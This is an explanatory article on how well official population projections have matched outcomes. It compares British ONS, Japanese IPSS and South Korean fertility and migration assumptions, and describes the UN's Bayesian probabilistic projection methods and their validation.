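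The model gives equal weight to every year since 1975, so the slow improvement in death rates since 2010 counts for less than the faster improvement before it. Whether this weighting is right depends on why improvement slowed, and fifteen years of data may not be enough to tell. The ONS publishes a variant in which death rates stop improving from 2049, but by then men's life expectancy has already risen by three years in the main projection.

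### The old-age dependency ratio

The government uses the old-age dependency ratio, which is the number of people at or above pension age for every 1,000 of working age, to help set pension policy. The Department for Work and Pensions also uses the ONS's life expectancy projections when it reviews the state pension age.

Most British projections overestimated the ratio. Those made between 1981 and 1994 showed it rising considerably, but no similar rise took place. Projections for England, Wales and Scotland were too high on average, with the largest error about 30 years ahead. Projections for Northern Ireland were consistently too low.

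The error in the ratio of pensioners to workers was smaller than it might have been because the projections had too few of both. Statisticians underestimated how long pensioners would live and how many working-age migrants there would be. Suppose a projection has 250 pensioners and 1,000 workers, but there are actually 275 and 1,100. The projected ratio is right, but the pension bill is 10% higher than planned, with 10% more workers to pay it. In Britain the projections usually underestimated workers by a larger percentage than pensioners, so each worker had fewer pensioners to support than projected.

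The averages for horizons of 30 to 40 years are less informative because only the oldest projections have run that long. Many of the projections from the 1970s had a ratio that was too low, which pulls these averages down. The projections made since 2000, in which the ratio was no longer too low, are too recent to be included in these averages. The government also keeps changing the pension age, which makes comparisons over time harder. It is rising from 66 to 67 between 2026 and 2028, which moves some people from the pensioner group to the working-age group without any change in the population.

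### The assumption that fertility will recover

In England, Wales and Scotland, statisticians have usually assumed that fertility would rise within a few years of the start of a projection. The assumption was strongest between 1973 and 1981, and some of the earlier series projected that fertility would return to the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, which it never did.

Births rose in the 2000s, sooner and faster than the statisticians had projected. Many of the projections happened to reach their second or third decade during this upturn, which is why the average error in births falls from 8.1% after ten years to 3.9% after 21. The smaller figure does not mean that the statisticians were better at predicting births 21 years ahead than ten.

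The total fertility rate then fell from 1.91 in 2012 to 1.40 in 2024. The Social Market Foundation notes that the 2016-based projections assumed a rate of 1.79 for 2023, when the actual rate was between 1.41 and 1.45. The projected rate was about a quarter too high after seven years, so a school that used it to plan its entering classes would have had a fifth fewer children than expected.

That error of about 0.35 children is much larger than the average of 0.2 that the ONS reports for fifteen years ahead. The average includes only projections made up to about 2008, so it leaves out those that missed the recent fall.

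The ONS has answered such criticism by repeating, in *National population projections* (Robards, 2025), that its projections are not forecasts and that it adjusts them as trends change. It also argues in its methods guide that comparing projections with outcomes does not measure "true accuracy", since later events may have been unforeseeable and governments may change policy in response to the projections. But it is hard to see how a projection of higher fertility could have caused fertility to fall, although a government could conceivably respond to a projected fall in births by paying families to have children.

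The ONS and its experts expect fertility to recover somewhat from the late 2020s as women have the children they have postponed. If women have their first child at 32 instead of 27, the total fertility rate falls while they wait, even if they end up with as many children. There is some precedent for late childbearing keeping family size up, since women born in 1975 had an average of 1.90 children, only moderately fewer than the 2.22 for those born in 1945. However, women born in 1995 have had fewer children than earlier generations had at the same age, and the ONS accepts that nobody yet knows how many they will eventually have. The Census Bureau relied on similar reasoning in the 1960s, but the postponed births it expected did not happen.

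The ONS has lowered its fertility assumption in each recent round and now expects only a small recovery, from 1.38 to 1.42 over twenty years. It also plans to review the method and may adopt a statistical model. If fertility stayed at 1.38, the long-term assumption would be about 3% too high, a far smaller error than that of the 2016-based series. The low variant allows for a further decline, to 1.22, but this is only 0.2 below the main series, and the 2016-based projection missed by more than that in seven years.

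The Foundation's own short-term forecast did no better. In January 2025, the Foundation thought the ONS was too pessimistic about the next few years. It expected a fertility rate of 1.46 to 1.49 in the mid-2020s, compared with 1.41 to 1.43 from the ONS. The ONS now puts the 2024 rate at 1.40. Some of the difference may come from revised estimates of the number of women, which change the rate even when the number of births is known.

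### The April 2026 projections

The ONS published its 2024-based projections on April 28, 2026. It projects that the UK population will rise from 69.3 million in mid-2024 to a peak of 72.5 million in 2054 and then decline. In the previous projections, the population grew until 2096.

| | 2022-based | 2024-based |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term net migration a year | 340,000 | 230,000 |
| Long-term total fertility rate | 1.45 | 1.42 |
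| Life expectancy in 2049, women | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Life expectancy in 2049, men | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Population in mid-2034 | 72.2 million | 71.0 million |
| Population in mid-2049 | 75.9 million | 72.4 million |
| Old-age dependency ratio in 2049 | 311 | 329 |

The 2022-based figures in this table seem to come from a variant with a faster fall in migration, which the ONS used in 2025 after finding its original series too high. The main series, published in January 2025, projected a population of 72.5 million in 2032. The new projection for that year is about 70.7 million, a reduction of 1.8 million in little more than a year.

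Migration accounts for most of the change. A reduction of 110,000 a year adds up to about 2.5 million people by 2049, out of a total reduction of 3.5 million, and those migrants would also have had children. The cut in the fertility rate from 1.45 to 1.42 matters much less, because it lowers births by about 2%, or some 13,000 of the projected births each year.

The population peaks when deaths exceed births by as many people as migration adds. The ONS projects that deaths will exceed births from the year to mid-2026, by an average of 45,000 a year up to 2034 and 137,000 a year over the next fifteen, as the large generations born after the Second World War reach old age. The gap is projected to reach 230,000 in about 2054, when the population stops growing. If migration were 340,000 a year, the gap would have to reach that number before growth ended. Because the gap widens slowly, a moderate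 reduction in the migration assumption moved the peak 42 years earlier, while the projected population for 2049 fell by less than 5%.

The date could easily move again. The ONS's low and high variants assume net migration of 105,000 and 455,000 a year, and the high figure is well above the assumption the ONS has just dropped.

Lower migration also means fewer workers. In 2049 there would be about 3.0 working-age people for each pensioner, compared with 3.2 in the previous projections. The projected number of very old people is more certain, because everyone who will be 85 or over in 2049 was at least 60 in 2024. The ONS expects this age group to double from 1.75 million in 2024 to 3.6 million in 2049.

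## Japan and South Korea: projecting births when fertility keeps falling

In Britain, errors in projected births and migration have often cancelled each other out in the total population. Japan and South Korea have less immigration and much lower fertility, so births matter more to the accuracy of their projections. Statisticians in both countries have usually expected fertility to level off or recover, but it has usually fallen further.

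### How Japan projects fertility

The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research (IPSS), a government institute, makes new projections for Japan about every five years. It projects fertility by cohort, as the U.S. Census Bureau did until 1992, and counts the children that women have by the age of 50. IPSS's *日本の将来推計人口（令和5年推計）* (2023), the report on its current series, uses this calculation:

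**children per woman = share who marry × children per couple × effect of divorce, widowhood and remarriage**

The calculation starts from marriage because few Japanese children have unmarried parents. IPSS sets target values for women born in 2005, who were 15 when the projection began. In the medium variant, 80.9% of them marry, and couples have 1.71 children on average. Divorce, widowhood and remarriage lower fertility by 3.4%. IPSS also multiplies by 0.963 to bring its survey data into line with registered births. This gives 0.809 × 1.71 × 0.966 × 0.963 = 1.29 children per woman.

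| | Born 1970 (actual) | Born 2005, low | Born 2005, medium | Born 2005, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at first marriage | 27.2 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| Never married by 50 | 15.0% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| Children per couple | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| Children per woman | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

Couples who marry later have fewer children on average, so IPSS assumes smaller families as the age at marriage rises. It also assumes that cohorts born between 1970 and 2005 move gradually towards the targets and that all later cohorts stay at them.

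IPSS also projects the ages at which each cohort has its children, so it can convert the results into yearly births. The births of 2035, for example, include those to 30-year-olds born in 2005 and 40-year-olds born in 1995.

The yearly fertility rate would be simpler to extend, but it can be misleading when people change the timing of births. Japan's rate dropped sharply in 1966 because many couples avoided having a child in the year of the Fire Horse, which is unlucky for girls according to superstition. IPSS's *将来人口推計とは* (2022), a guide to its methods, shows no such drop in the number of children that each cohort eventually had.

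### Assumed and actual fertility in Japan since 1976

IPSS's *将来人口推計の方法と検証* (2016), a review of the institute's past projections, lists the medium assumptions of every series up to 2012. The table adds the two later series and recent fertility rates.

| Series | Rate at the start | Medium assumption | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1.91 | 2.10 in 1987 | 1.76 in 1985 |
| 1981 | 1.74 | 2.09 in 2025 | 1.14 in 2025 |
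| 1986 | 1.76 | 2.00 in 2025 | 1.14 in 2025 |
| 1992 | 1.53 | 1.80 in 2025 | 1.14 in 2025 |
| 1997 | 1.42 | 1.38 in 2000, 1.61 in 2030 | 1.36 in 2000, 1.14 in 2025 |
| 2002 | 1.36 | 1.31 in 2007, 1.39 in 2049 | 1.26 in 2005, 1.14 in 2025 |
| 2006 | 1.26 | 1.21 in 2013, 1.26 in 2055 | 1.39 in 2010, 1.45 in 2015 |
| 2012 | 1.39 | 1.33 in 2024, 1.35 in 2060 | 1.45 in 2015, 1.15 in 2024 |
| 2017 | 1.45 | 1.44 in 2065 | 1.33 in 2020, 1.14 in 2025 |
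| 2023 | 1.33 | 1.27 in 2025, 1.36 in 2070 | 1.14 in 2025 |

The fertility rates that IPSS assumed for 2025 in its 1981, 1986 and 1992 series were 83%, 75% and 58% too high.

In 1986, IPSS knew that women in their twenties were marrying less and having fewer children. But surveys showed no change in how many wanted to marry or how many children they planned to have, so IPSS assumed that women were postponing births and would still have about two children each. The U.S. Census Bureau had relied on similar surveys in the 1960s, and both agencies projected too many births.

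IPSS then made a series of reasonable cuts to its fertility assumptions, but made each one only after a new cause of low fertility had appeared in the data. In 1992 it allowed for late marriage reducing the number of children women eventually have. In 1997 it added a rise in the number of women who never marry, because marriage rates had also fallen among women in their thirties. In 2002 it added smaller families among married couples. In 2006 it added more divorce and assumed that women would make up fewer of the births they had postponed.

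The 2006 projections were the exception, because they assumed fertility that was too low. Japan's fertility rate rose from 1.26 children per woman in 2005 to 1.45 in 2015, partly because women over 30 were having some of the children they had postponed. IPSS raised its assumption in 2012, and fertility started falling again a few years later.

A constant fertility rate, the naive benchmark, would also have been too high for 2025 in every series. It would still have been more accurate than the 1981, 1986 and 1992 assumptions that fertility would rise. More recently, IPSS has done slightly better than the benchmark. Its 2012 assumption for 2024 was 0.18 too high, compared with 0.24 for a constant rate.

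### Japanese births in 2024 and 2025

Japanese nationals had 671,236 babies in 2025, 14,937 fewer than in 2024, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. The main tables of the 2023 projection also include babies of foreign residents, so their figures are not directly comparable with this count. IPSS publishes separate projections for Japanese nationals, but gives their births only for the medium variant.

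| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese nationals, actual | 686,000 | 671,000 |
| Japanese nationals, medium variant | 755,000 | 749,000 |
| All residents, medium variant | 779,000 | 774,000 |
| All residents, low variant | 690,000 | 681,000 |

Japan's medium-variant projection of births was 10% too high in 2024 and 12% too high in 2025. It had projected that births to Japanese nationals would not fall to the actual 2025 level until about 2040.

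Excluding foreign babies, Japan's actual births were 2% to 3% above the low variant in 2024 and 2025. They were below the low variant for all residents only because that variant includes foreign babies and the actual count does not. The medium variant includes about 25,000 foreign babies a year, and subtracting that number from the low variant leaves roughly 666,000 births in 2024 and 656,000 in 2025. The projected and actual fertility rates use the same definition, so they can be compared directly. The actual rate in 2025 was 1.14, compared with 1.12 in the low variant and 1.27 in the medium variant.

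The 2017 series has done worse. IPSS's medium variant was almost exactly right for births in 2016 but 7% too high for 2021. For 2025, it projected 825,000 births to Japanese nationals, which was 23% too many. The low variant projected 700,000, which was also too high.

Births have recently risen again, even though 2026 is another Fire Horse year. CNA's *Japan records first rise in births in 11 years* (2026) reports that Tokyo had 41,745 births, nearly 5% more than in the same period of 2025. Even if births rose by 5% nationwide, there would be only about 705,000 in 2026, compared with 744,000 in the medium variant.

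Part of the fertility recovery that IPSS assumes also comes from how the official rate is defined. In the medium variant, this rate rises from 1.23 in 2023 to 1.36 in 2070. It includes births to foreign women with Japanese fathers but leaves those women out of the denominator, so it rises as the foreign population grows. For Japanese women alone, IPSS projects a smaller rise, from 1.20 to 1.29.

### South Korea's successive low points

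Statistics Korea has made larger errors in a shorter time. Its projections for 2010 to 2060 put the 2022 fertility rate at 1.37 in the medium variant and 1.00 in the low variant, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. The actual rate was 0.78, so even the low variant was 28% too high.

In later series the agency kept expecting fertility to reach a low point soon and then recover.

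| Series | Assumed low point | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.18 in 2016 | Fertility kept falling |
| 2019 | 0.86 in 2021 | 0.78 in 2022 |
| 2021 | 0.70 in 2024 | 0.72 in 2023, when births reached their low |
| 2023 | 0.65 in 2025 | Births were already rising |

Asia Business Daily's *Country with Birth Rate '0.7'... "Youth Population Halved by 2040"* reports that the budget office of South Korea's parliament criticized the country's statistics agency for projecting a rebound in fertility every time. The office made its own projection without a rebound, which had 1.25 million fewer young people and 860,000 fewer infants than the agency's.

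The agency has also lowered the level to which it expects fertility to recover. An IPSS comparison of national methods gives the 2019 series a long-run rate of 1.27, with a low variant of 1.10. In the 2023 series, the medium rate reaches 1.08 in 2072, according to KTVZ's *South Korea to see population plummet to 1970s levels, government says*. The 2023 medium rate is therefore slightly below the low variant from four years earlier.

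The Korea Times (2025) gives South Korea's projected population in 2072 as 42.8 million in the high variant, 36.2 million in the medium and 30.1 million in the low. All three are well below the 2022 population of 51.7 million.

The 2021 series came close to the actual low point. Kim (2024) reported that births fell to 230,000 in 2023, when the fertility rate was 0.72. Births then rose in 2024 and 2025. But in December 2023 Statistics Korea had replaced the 2021 assumption with a deeper and later low point of 0.65 in 2025 (The Japan Times, 2023). At that rate, births could have exceeded their 2023 level only if the number of women of childbearing age had grown by more than a tenth in two years. So after a series of projections that were too high, the agency seems to have made one that was too low just before births began to rise.

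### The case for and against a recovery

The main argument for assuming a recovery, which the ONS also uses in Britain, is that postponed births lower the yearly fertility rate only temporarily. *合計特殊出生率について*, a note from Japan's health ministry (MHLW), explains that the yearly rate combines women from different cohorts. If younger women are waiting to have children and older women had theirs early, the yearly rate is lower than the average number of children either group will end up having.

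Suppose women in every cohort have an average of 1.5 children, but the average age at which they give birth rises by one year over a decade. Nine years' worth of births then fall across ten calendar years, so the yearly rate is about 1.35. When the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 1.5, even though women are having no more children over their lives.

Japan's experience from 2005 to 2015 supports this argument. In 2006, IPSS assumed that women would later have few of the births they had postponed. They had more than expected, and IPSS had to raise its projections.

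Japanese women have not made up all the births they postponed. Women born in 1960 had 1.81 children on average, while those born in 1970 had 1.45. These women have finished having children, so postponement cannot explain the difference. By a rough calculation, a third of the fall came from more women never marrying and two thirds from smaller families among those who married. In 1986, IPSS expected women born around this time to have around two children each.

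Postponing births can itself reduce the number of children a woman eventually has. A woman who marries at 35 has less time to have a second child than one who marries at 27, and may no longer be able to. The disagreement is therefore about how many postponed births eventually happen. Nobody can measure this fully until the women reach about 50, which will be around 2055 for those born in 2005.

Postponement alone probably cannot explain the gap between South Korea's current fertility rate and the assumed recovery. If women were going to have 1.08 children each, a yearly rate of 0.72 would mean that the average age at birth was rising by about four months a year, or more than three years a decade. In Japan, the average age at first marriage rose by only 1.5 years between the 1960 and 1970 cohorts. The comparison is rough because marriage and birth are different events, but it suggests that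 South Korean women would have to have more children than they are now on course to have for the rate to reach 1.08.

The United Nations also assumes a fertility rebound in South Korea, according to Our World in Data (2026), so agreement between the two projections is weak evidence that fertility will recover.

### What the rise in South Korean births means

The recent increase could be the start of the recovery that Statistics Korea expected, but it has two other possible explanations. Women from the relatively large generation born in the early 1990s have been reaching their thirties, when many South Koreans now have children. Couples who put off weddings during the pandemic have also been marrying and starting families.

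These possible causes would affect the fertility rate differently. If there are 5% more women in their early thirties and they have children at the same rate as before, births to that age group rise by 5% but the fertility rate does not change. Delayed marriages raise both births and the fertility rate, but only until the couples who waited have had their children. In a lasting recovery, the rate would stay up after that, and women now in their twenties would eventually have more children than women slightly older than them.

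Two years of rising births are too few to tell which of these is happening. KIHASA, a South Korean state institute for health and welfare research, estimates that the trend in births changed direction in 2023, but leaves open whether a sustained increase has begun.

Even if the recovery is real, the fertility rate would have to rise by half from its 2023 level to reach the agency's long-run assumption of 1.08. The increase so far is better evidence that the agency's latest projected low point was too low than that its long-run assumption is right.

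### When an error in births reaches schools and the workforce

In its 2022 guide, IPSS compared the 2017 series with the population in 2019. The projected total was 394,000 people, or 0.31%, too low. Underestimating migration lowered the total by 444,000, while errors in fertility and mortality raised it by 38,000 and 11,000. IPSS concluded that fertility had only a slight effect.

That was true of the total population, but projected births for 2019 were already 4.5% too high. An error in births affects the total slowly because each year's babies are less than 1% of the population. It affects schools much sooner. Children born from 2016 to 2021 will be 6 to 11 years old at the end of 2027, roughly primary school age. Leaving aside migration and deaths, the 2017 medium variant has 2.9% too many of these children, and 7% too many of those born in 2021. It has 23% too many children born in 2025,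 most of whom will start school in 2032.

To show how the effect spreads, the table gives the error in the medium variant of the 2023 series if births follow the low variant instead.

| Year | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–64 | Ages 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | +8% | 0 | 0 | +0.8% |
| 2035 | +15% | 0 | 0 | +1.3% |
| 2045 | +20% | +1.7% | 0 | +2.6% |
| 2070 | +40% | +11% | 0 | +8.4% |

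The two variants do not differ at ages 15 to 64 until after 2035. Since most Japanese people stay in education past 15, employers would notice little difference before about 2040.

Older projections have run long enough to show these effects. This table compares four of them with the 2015 population given in *日本の将来推計人口（平成29年推計）の概要* (2017), Japan's health ministry's summary of the 2017 projections.

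| Series | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–64 | Ages 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | +50% | +5.4% | −9.5% | +7.0% |
| 1992 | +33% | +0.2% | −7.3% | +2.3% |
| 1997 | +12% | −0.9% | −5.9% | −0.5% |
| 2006 | −7% | −0.6% | −0.3% | −1.3% |

The total in the 1997 series was almost right because IPSS had projected 2 million too many children and 2 million too few old people. These errors would have misled anyone who used the series to plan schools or pensions.

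A recovery in fertility would take about 20 years to reach the workforce. Statistics Korea assumes a fertility rate above 1.0 after 2036 but still projects that the population aged 15 to 64 will fall from 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.9 million in 2072, according to Daum's *Population forecast to drop below 50 million by 2033*.

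## The United Nations world projections: probabilities in place of high and low variants

South Korea's fertility rate in 2022 was below even the low variant of the projections that began in 2010. Users could not tell whether Statistics Korea thought such a result had one chance in five or one in a hundred, because a variant has no probability attached. The United Nations' world projections long had the same defect. The UN now also publishes prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability.

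### What is wrong with high and low variants

The UN still publishes high and low variants beside the intervals. According to the UN Population Division's methodology report for the current edition, *World Population Prospects 2024*, the variants differ from the main series only in fertility. In every country, the difference grows from 0.25 children per woman in 2024 to 0.5 in 2034.

Keyfitz objected in 1981 that users cannot tell how far to trust the middle figure when the high and low figures come without probabilities. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* quotes his argument that users skilled enough to choose between sets of assumptions could do the whole calculation themselves, while users who simply pick the result that looks best "might as well choose among a set of random numbers".

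Keyfitz also gave the example of a town planning a reservoir. Building it too large wastes some money, but building it too small means paying for a second one. Suppose each person the reservoir cannot serve costs the town four times as much as unused capacity for one person. The cheapest plan on average is then a reservoir with an 80% chance of being large enough. The town cannot work out that size from a high and a low variant.

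The variants also assume that all errors run in the same direction. In the UN's high variant, fertility is above the main series in every country and every year to 2100. Fertility will probably be higher than projected in some countries and lower in others, so the errors will partly cancel in the world total. If the world had 100 countries of equal size, each with a typical error of 10%, and all the errors had the same sign, the world total would also be off by 10%. If the errors were independent, the typical error in the total would be 10% divided by the square root of 100, or 1%. The actual error is somewhere between these, because fertility in neighboring countries often changes together.

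Half a child is also a much larger proportional change in some countries than in others. It is about 70% of South Korea's fertility rate in 2023, but only 8% of Burkina Faso's rate of 6.1 between 2005 and 2010. Alkema, Gerland and colleagues found in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* that the range between the variants is too narrow where women have three or more children on average, and too wide where they have fewer. For Burkina Faso, they reported a central projection of 75 million people in 2100 and an 80% prediction interval of 41 to 126 million, much wider than the range between the variants.

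Fixed scenarios are still useful for finding out what causes a projected change. The 2024 edition has thirteen, including one with no migration and one in which fertility moves to replacement level immediately.

### Three ways to put limits on a projection

*Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* describes three ways to set upper and lower limits for a projection. A forecaster can choose high and low assumptions that seem reasonable, calculate how much birth and death rates have varied in the past, or measure the errors of earlier projections and assume future errors will be similar.

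High and low projections based on reasonable-looking assumptions can have very different odds of containing the actual outcome. The statistician Juha Alho calculated that actual births would fall between the Census Bureau's high and low projections less than two-thirds of the time. The Bureau's range for deaths was wide enough to contain about 95% of short-term outcomes. Both ranges were labeled "high" and "low", so users would have had no reason to suspect the difference.

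Measuring past errors avoids such guesswork, but it works only if future errors resemble past ones. Smith and Sincich found support for this assumption in simple projections of American counties. Beaumont and Isserman, studying projections for American states, found that the spread of errors changed with the period and the method, and saw no pattern that a forecaster could use to choose a past period.

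The UN's method relies mainly on how much fertility, life expectancy and migration have varied in the past. The interview *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024) describes how it began. In 2004 Thomas Buettner of the UN Population Division contacted Adrian Raftery, a statistician who had helped develop probabilistic methods for projecting bowhead whale numbers. Raftery's group had a fertility model ready by 2009. The UN used the model's median as the main fertility assumption in the 2010 edition of its projections, and in July 2014 it issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries.

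### Fertility

The model divides a country's fertility history into three phases. In the first, fertility is high and stable. In the second, it falls, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The third begins when fertility, averaged over five-year periods, has dropped below two children per woman and then risen for two periods in a row. Every country has now left the first phase, so the UN models only the second and third.

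Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, give the equations for five-year steps. The UN has used one-year steps since 2022. During the decline, the equation for each country is:

**f(t+1) = f(t) − r(f(t)) + a(t)**

Here f(t) is the total fertility rate in period t, and r(f(t)) is the decline that the model expects at that level of fertility. The last term, a(t), is a random amount that averages zero and allows fertility to fall by more or less than expected. Slightly rearranged, the expected decline is:

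**r(f) = d × [S(f; L, v) − S(f; H, w)]**

**S(x; m, s) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−4.39 × (x − m) ÷ s))**

S follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as x increases. It equals one half at the midpoint, x = m, and s is the distance in x over which it rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In the equation for r, d is approximately the fastest decline the country reaches. The decline speeds up around the high fertility level H and slows around the low level L. The widths w and v determine how gradually each change happens.

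Suppose a country has d = 0.4, L = 2.5 and v = 2, and its fertility is already well below H. The model's expected fall in fertility over the next five years is 0.40 at five children per woman, 0.36 at 3.5, 0.20 at 2.5 and 0.04 at 1.5.

Each country therefore has five unknown numbers, but when Raftery and colleagues developed the method, most countries had at most twelve five-year observations to estimate them from. A country whose fertility had only just started to fall had almost no useful data. Before 2010, UN analysts dealt with this by choosing one of three standard curves for each country.

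The new method instead uses a Bayesian hierarchical model. "Bayesian" means that the statisticians start with a broad range of possible values and narrow it as they add data. The model treats each country's five numbers as draws from a worldwide distribution, and estimates that distribution and the countries' numbers together. A country's own data largely determine its curve if it has a long record of falling fertility, but if its decline has just begun, the curve depends mostly on what happened in other countries.

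This produces many plausible curves instead of a single best one. For the 2024 edition, the UN generated 250,000 curves and used a sample of them to simulate 2,000 future fertility paths for each country where fertility was still declining. Alkema and colleagues' central projection for Burkina Faso was 2.1 children per woman by the end of the century, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 3.0.

Once a path reaches the third phase, a different equation applies:

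**f(t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(t) − μ) + e(t)**

Here μ is the long-run level of fertility, and ρ is the share of the gap between current fertility and μ that remains after one period. The random term e(t) again averages zero. If μ is 1.8, ρ is 0.9 and fertility is now 1.5, expected fertility in the next period is 1.53. Fertility drifts towards μ and then fluctuates around it. Both μ and ρ differ between countries and are estimated in the same hierarchical way.

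### Life expectancy

The UN projects life expectancy at birth for women first:

**ℓ(t+1) = ℓ(t) + g(ℓ(t)) + e(t)**

**g(ℓ) = k × S₁(ℓ) − (k − z) × S₂(ℓ)**

In these equations, ℓ(t) is life expectancy in period t, g is the expected gain and e(t) is a random term. S₁ and S₂ are S-shaped curves like those in the fertility model, but S₂ rises at a higher life expectancy than S₁. The expected gain therefore starts small, approaches k as countries prevent more deaths in childhood, and then falls towards z as most of the remaining deaths occur in old age.

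The long-run gain in life expectancy, z, has a large effect on projections to 2100 but is hard to estimate from the available data. Average lifespans cannot rise faster than the longest lifespans forever, so the UN constrains z to around 1.25 years per decade, the pace at which the highest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway has risen since about 1970.

The UN projects men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap between the sexes from women's life expectancy. The gap tends to widen until women's life expectancy reaches about 75, and then to narrow. The UN leaves 2020 to 2023 out of the model and assumes that life expectancy returned to its pre-pandemic path in 2024, with exceptions for a few countries in crisis.

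The method still requires much judgement. UN analysts decided that the model's standard results were too optimistic for 56 countries and areas and too pessimistic for another 24, including Japan, and restricted the model's parameters for all of them. In some countries child mortality had fallen so quickly that the model would have projected them to rise from the bottom of their region to the top by 2100. The analysts may well be right, but the width of the resulting intervals depends on their opinions as well as on past variation.

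### Migration

Until 2024, the UN used a single migration assumption for each country, so its intervals left out migration errors. The 2024 edition uses a model from *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration* (Azose and Raftery, 2015). The model projects net migration per 1,000 inhabitants with an equation of the same form as the one for fertility after the decline. Each country's migration rate drifts towards its own long-run rate, with random disturbances.

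Everyone who emigrates from one country immigrates to another, so net migration for the whole world must be zero. Simulating each country separately does not guarantee this. The UN therefore adds up all countries' net migration in every simulated year and spreads any surplus or shortfall across them in proportion to their populations.

The Population Division writes that any long-range migration assumption is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". Its analysts changed more in the migration model than in the other two. For 42 countries they chose which past years the model should use. For 28 they set a year by which migration would return to a normal level (2026 for Ukraine), often assuming that two-thirds of recent refugees would go home by then. For 32 countries they also fixed the central migration rate over much of the century. Mexico's rate, for example, is a net loss of 0.8 people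 per 1,000 in every year from 2024 to 2100.

### From simulated paths to prediction intervals

The cohort-component method needs birth and death rates at each age, whereas the models project only one fertility rate and one life expectancy for each sex. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, describe how the UN converts one into the other. For countries with the best death records, it uses a version of the Lee-Carter model, a standard way of extrapolating death rates by age. The calculation for each period is then:

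**n(t+1) = P(t) × n(t) + m(t)**

The list n(t) gives the number of people in each age group, P(t) is the matrix of birth rates and survival shares that Leslie introduced, and m(t) is net migration at each age. An ordinary projection uses the same equation, but the UN repeats the calculation 2,000 times for each country, each time with a different simulated path of fertility, life expectancy and migration.

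For any future year, this gives 2,000 possible populations. The 80% prediction interval leaves out the lowest and highest 200, and the 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 50. The same procedure gives an interval for the number of children, deaths or anything else the calculation produces.

To get an interval for the world, the UN adds the countries' populations together within each of the 2,000 simulations and then finds the interval for the totals. Adding up the ends of the countries' intervals would bring back the assumption that every country's projection is wrong in the same direction. The UN also makes fertility errors more alike in countries that border each other, lie in the same region or had the same colonial ruler after 1945.

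The UN calculates its main series separately. It uses the average of the simulated paths for fertility and life expectancy and the median of those for migration, so its population figures may not exactly match the median of the 2,000 results.

The intervals show that some results are far more certain than others. In an early application of the method, without probabilistic migration, Raftery and colleagues projected with 80% probability that Egypt would have between 96 and 184 million people in 2100. They were more certain that its population would age. At the time of the study, Egypt had 10.7 people aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over, and the 80% interval for 2100 was 1.0 to 2.0. Nearly all the simulations projected an older population for Egypt in 2100 than any country had when the study was done.

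### Tests on past data

An 80% interval should contain the actual result about 80% of the time. To test this, Raftery and colleagues fitted their fertility and life expectancy models only to data from 1950 to 1990, then projected the populations of 159 countries to 2010. They describe the projections as reasonably accurate and the intervals as reasonably well calibrated, meaning that roughly the right share of actual results fell inside them. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, a review of the field, also concludes that validation tests support the intervals.

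This is better evidence than exists for most official variants, but it covers only twenty years, and the UN publishes intervals for more than seventy. Over twenty years, an error in projected fertility affects only the projected numbers of children and the youngest adults. The 159 countries are also not 159 independent tests, because fertility fell in many of them at the same time and for similar reasons.

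The test left out 38 countries with widespread HIV/AIDS epidemics, where life expectancy would have been especially hard to project from 1990. The UN has since extended the method to such countries. The test also came before the probabilistic migration model of 2024. The statisticians fitted the models without the data after 1990, but they designed them around 2009, when they already knew how fertility had changed since 1990.

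The UN's intervals allow for uncertainty in its estimates of past fertility, but not in the base population or in past death and migration rates. Errors in the base population matter most in the first few years of a projection, so the intervals for those years may be too narrow in countries without a recent census.

### The UN's record

*Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* reports that Stoto (1983) found a typical error of 0.28 percentage points in the average annual growth rate in earlier UN projections for developed regions. An error of that size adds up to about 6% of the population after 20 years and 15% after 50. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third would be larger. The typical error in Census Bureau projections up to 1970 was 0.52 points, but Stoto had few of those projections to study and thought the UN figure was the better guide to American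 errors as well.

Keyfitz found that errors shrank over the series of UN projections made between 1958 and 1968. He suggested that better data on population size and growth were part of the reason, but left open whether the improvement would continue or was only chance. American projections also improved when birth rates became steadier.

More recent editions have revised the projections both up and down. The 2008 edition ended in 2050, with a world population of 9 billion. The 2010 edition, the first to use the new fertility model, projected that fertility would fall more slowly in Africa than demographers had expected and rise gradually in Europe. Its projected world population reached 10 billion in 2100. The 2024 edition projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100, according to the UN press release carried by Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within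 This Century* (2024). The 2100 figure is 700 million, or 6%, lower than the UN projected a decade earlier.

### The chance that world population will peak this century

The UN's estimate of the probability that world population will peak this century has changed far more than its projection of the population itself. Around 2014, the UN put the chance that growth would stop before 2100 at about 30%, and Alkema and colleagues wrote that stabilization this century was unlikely. By 2024, the UN put the chance at 80%. *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the UN's summary of results, attributes the change to fertility falling unexpectedly fast in some of the most populous countries. John Wilmoth, the head of the UN Population Division, called it "a major change" in the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024).

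A 6% revision could have this effect because the UN expects very little growth near the end of the century. The ONS moved Britain's projected peak by 42 years for a similar reason.

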